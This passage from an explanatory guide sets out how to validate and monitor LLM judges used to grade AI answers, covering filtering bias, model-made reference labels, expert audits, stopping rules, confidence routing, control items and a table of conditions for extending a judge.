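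Any filter might do this to some extent, since pairs that a single human judge rejected were also harder for the models, by 13.7 points. But the gap was larger for the LLM filter, and a repeat of the study in Dutch found it again (13.4 points). The filter also wasn't very good at finding bad labels. Of the 426 French pairs it removed, only 85 had labels that people failed to support, and it kept another 27 pairs with such labels.

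The ranking of the ten models barely changed, so filtering does little harm if evaluators only want to know which model is best. But scores published after filtering would make all of them look too good. In medicine, an LLM filter might delete a question because its answer differs from the physicians'. If most models make the same mistake about a drug, the filter would delete the questions that could expose it. It's safer to have the LLM flag questions and a physician decide which to remove. A physician should also check some of the questions the LLM didn't flag.

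### When a model makes the reference labels

Evaluators sometimes use a model's labels as the standard for testing other models. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a test suite of 54 directories of code. Senior engineers scored 15 of them on a five-point scale. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to score the other 39. Wahi measured that gap on the same 15 directories used for tuning, so the model's error on the other 39 is probably larger.

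A simplified example with yes-or-no labels shows how the test suite could score a worse judge above a perfect one. Suppose the engineers' 15 labels are all correct and 90% of the model's 39 labels are correct. A perfect judge would agree with 93% of the 54 labels. A judge that is right only 90% of the time, but makes the same mistakes as the labeling model, would agree with 97%.

Wahi admits that most of the suite measures agreement with a calibrated model, and says the alternative was no benchmark at all. That can be reasonable for a team's internal work, but anyone who publishes such results should say which labels came from a model and report results on the expert-labeled items separately, even if there are only 15.

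### Checking every new group and deciding when to stop

The most reliable safeguard is to have experts label a fresh random sample from each new field, AI system or other group, because an overall check can miss a failure in one of them. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), an extension of 485 items passed both overall tests, but the judge's alignment on one category, precise instruction following, was only 0.377.

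Even a separate check can miss a rare fault. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) rechecked its judge on answers from five newer models before using it on those models, which is good practice. The judge agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 answers when assessing whether each answer described its own method faithfully. But it called every answer faithful, so it missed all three inaccurate ones. The researchers examined the types of disagreement and decided to keep the judge. Three inaccurate answers are far too few to measure the judge's sensitivity, but the result gives no reason to think it can detect such answers.

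Experts looking for missed harm can concentrate on the answers the judge didn't flag. In the new medical field, 500 of the 9,050 answers the judge doesn't flag are harmful, or 5.5%. If its old error rates still held and 6% of all answers were harmful, it would miss only 120, or 1.3% of those it didn't flag. A physician who reads 100 randomly chosen unflagged answers should therefore find five or six harmful ones, compared with about one if the old rates held.

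Before seeing the results, evaluators should decide how many harmful answers would make them stop using the judge in the new field. They could stop if the physician finds at least four among the 100. This rule would catch the fall in sensitivity about 80% of the time and wrongly reject an unchanged judge about 5% of the time. With 200 answers and a threshold of at least seven, the figures are about 93% and 2%.

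*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also advises setting thresholds in advance and gives a correlation above 0.7 as an example. That threshold suits rankings but not pass marks, so the stopping rule has to match how evaluators will use the labels. I know of no experiment that measures how much stopping rules improve evaluations, but without a stopping rule it's easy to explain away a bad result.

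### Sending uncertain answers to experts

Evaluators can also have the judge report its confidence and send the answers it is unsure about to experts. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (Azamnouri, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites a software engineering study in which LLMs could replace 9% to 33% of manual labeling this way without significantly changing the agreement between raters. That reduction is useful but modest, and similar agreement doesn't prove that the labels were as accurate.

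This method misses confident errors. On the original 10,000 answers, the example judge misses 200 harmful answers and wrongly flags 450 safe ones. Suppose physicians review the 1,000 answers on which it is least confident, and correct 270 of the false alarms but only 60 of the missed harmful answers. Total errors fall by about half, from 650 to 320, but 140 harmful answers still get through. This could easily happen, because a judge that was never trained on a drug interaction can be highly confident that an answer ignoring it is safe. Confidence is therefore likely to be least helpful in a new field, even though evaluators particularly need it there.

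Sending experts the answers on which several judges disagree has the same weakness. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) warns that LLMs can agree with each other without agreeing with people. When Tseng and colleagues had three models discuss their labels, the models still disagreed on fewer than ten items after two rounds, but many of the labels they agreed on were wrong. Discussion was unlikely to produce the correct label if none of the three had started with it.

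Physicians should therefore also read a random sample of the confident answers. If they read 180 of the remaining 9,000, each answer they read represents 50. They would find about three harmful ones, which suggests that the judge missed about 150. This estimate is rough, but if physicians read only the doubtful answers, no statistical correction can recover the error rate on the confident ones.

Some answers, such as those that recommend a drug dose for an infant, should go to an expert no matter how confident the judge is. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends using judges mainly for screening and not as the final authority on high-stakes decisions.

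### Keeping the judge fixed

Evaluators should record the exact model version, prompt and settings, and the software that reads the judge's output. In one of Wahi's experiments, an automated optimizer replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing scores, and the software silently filled in a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because the engineers' scores were usually near the middle of the scale.

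To detect such changes, evaluators can regularly rerun the judge on a fixed set of expert-labeled control items. A run of 200 items would cost $24 at the Rwandan study's 12 cents per answer. A few verdicts will differ between runs even when the judge is unchanged. In Norman and colleagues' tests, a single run matched the judge's majority verdict about 97% of the time on MT-Bench. Evaluators should measure this variation first and investigate when more verdicts change than usual.

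Control items can detect changes in the judge, but not in the answers it grades. A judge could label all of last year's control items correctly and still miss most of a new system's errors, so evaluators also need fresh random samples of the new system's answers. The control items should stay private, because a judge trained on them could look better than it is. Singh and colleagues found that nearly all their judges did better on questions they had seen in training, even when the answers were new.

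Fiedler notes that if the provider retires or updates the judge, evaluators can run the replacement on the answers experts have already labeled to calculate its error rates. They don't need new expert labels as long as those answers still represent the material the new judge will label.

### Conditions for each kind of extension

The table lists the main extensions from least to most demanding. Each assumes the judge has already passed on the original validation sample for the same purpose.

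| Extension | What evaluators need first |
|---|---|
| The rest of a set from which experts labeled a random sample | The same judge, prompt and rubric |
| The same set with an updated judge | A rerun on the existing expert-labeled items, with new error rates |
| Later answers from the same AI system | Stable results on control items and a small random expert audit of recent answers |
| A new AI system | Expert labels on a random sample of its answers, with separate error rates |
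| A changed rubric | New expert labels for every criterion whose meaning changed, and a new test of the judge |
| A new field | Experts from that field, a guideline they have practiced on, a new measure of expert–expert agreement and a full validation sample |

When several things change at once, the strictest condition applies. A new AI system that answers questions in a new field needs the full validation, even if the judge did well on the old system and field.
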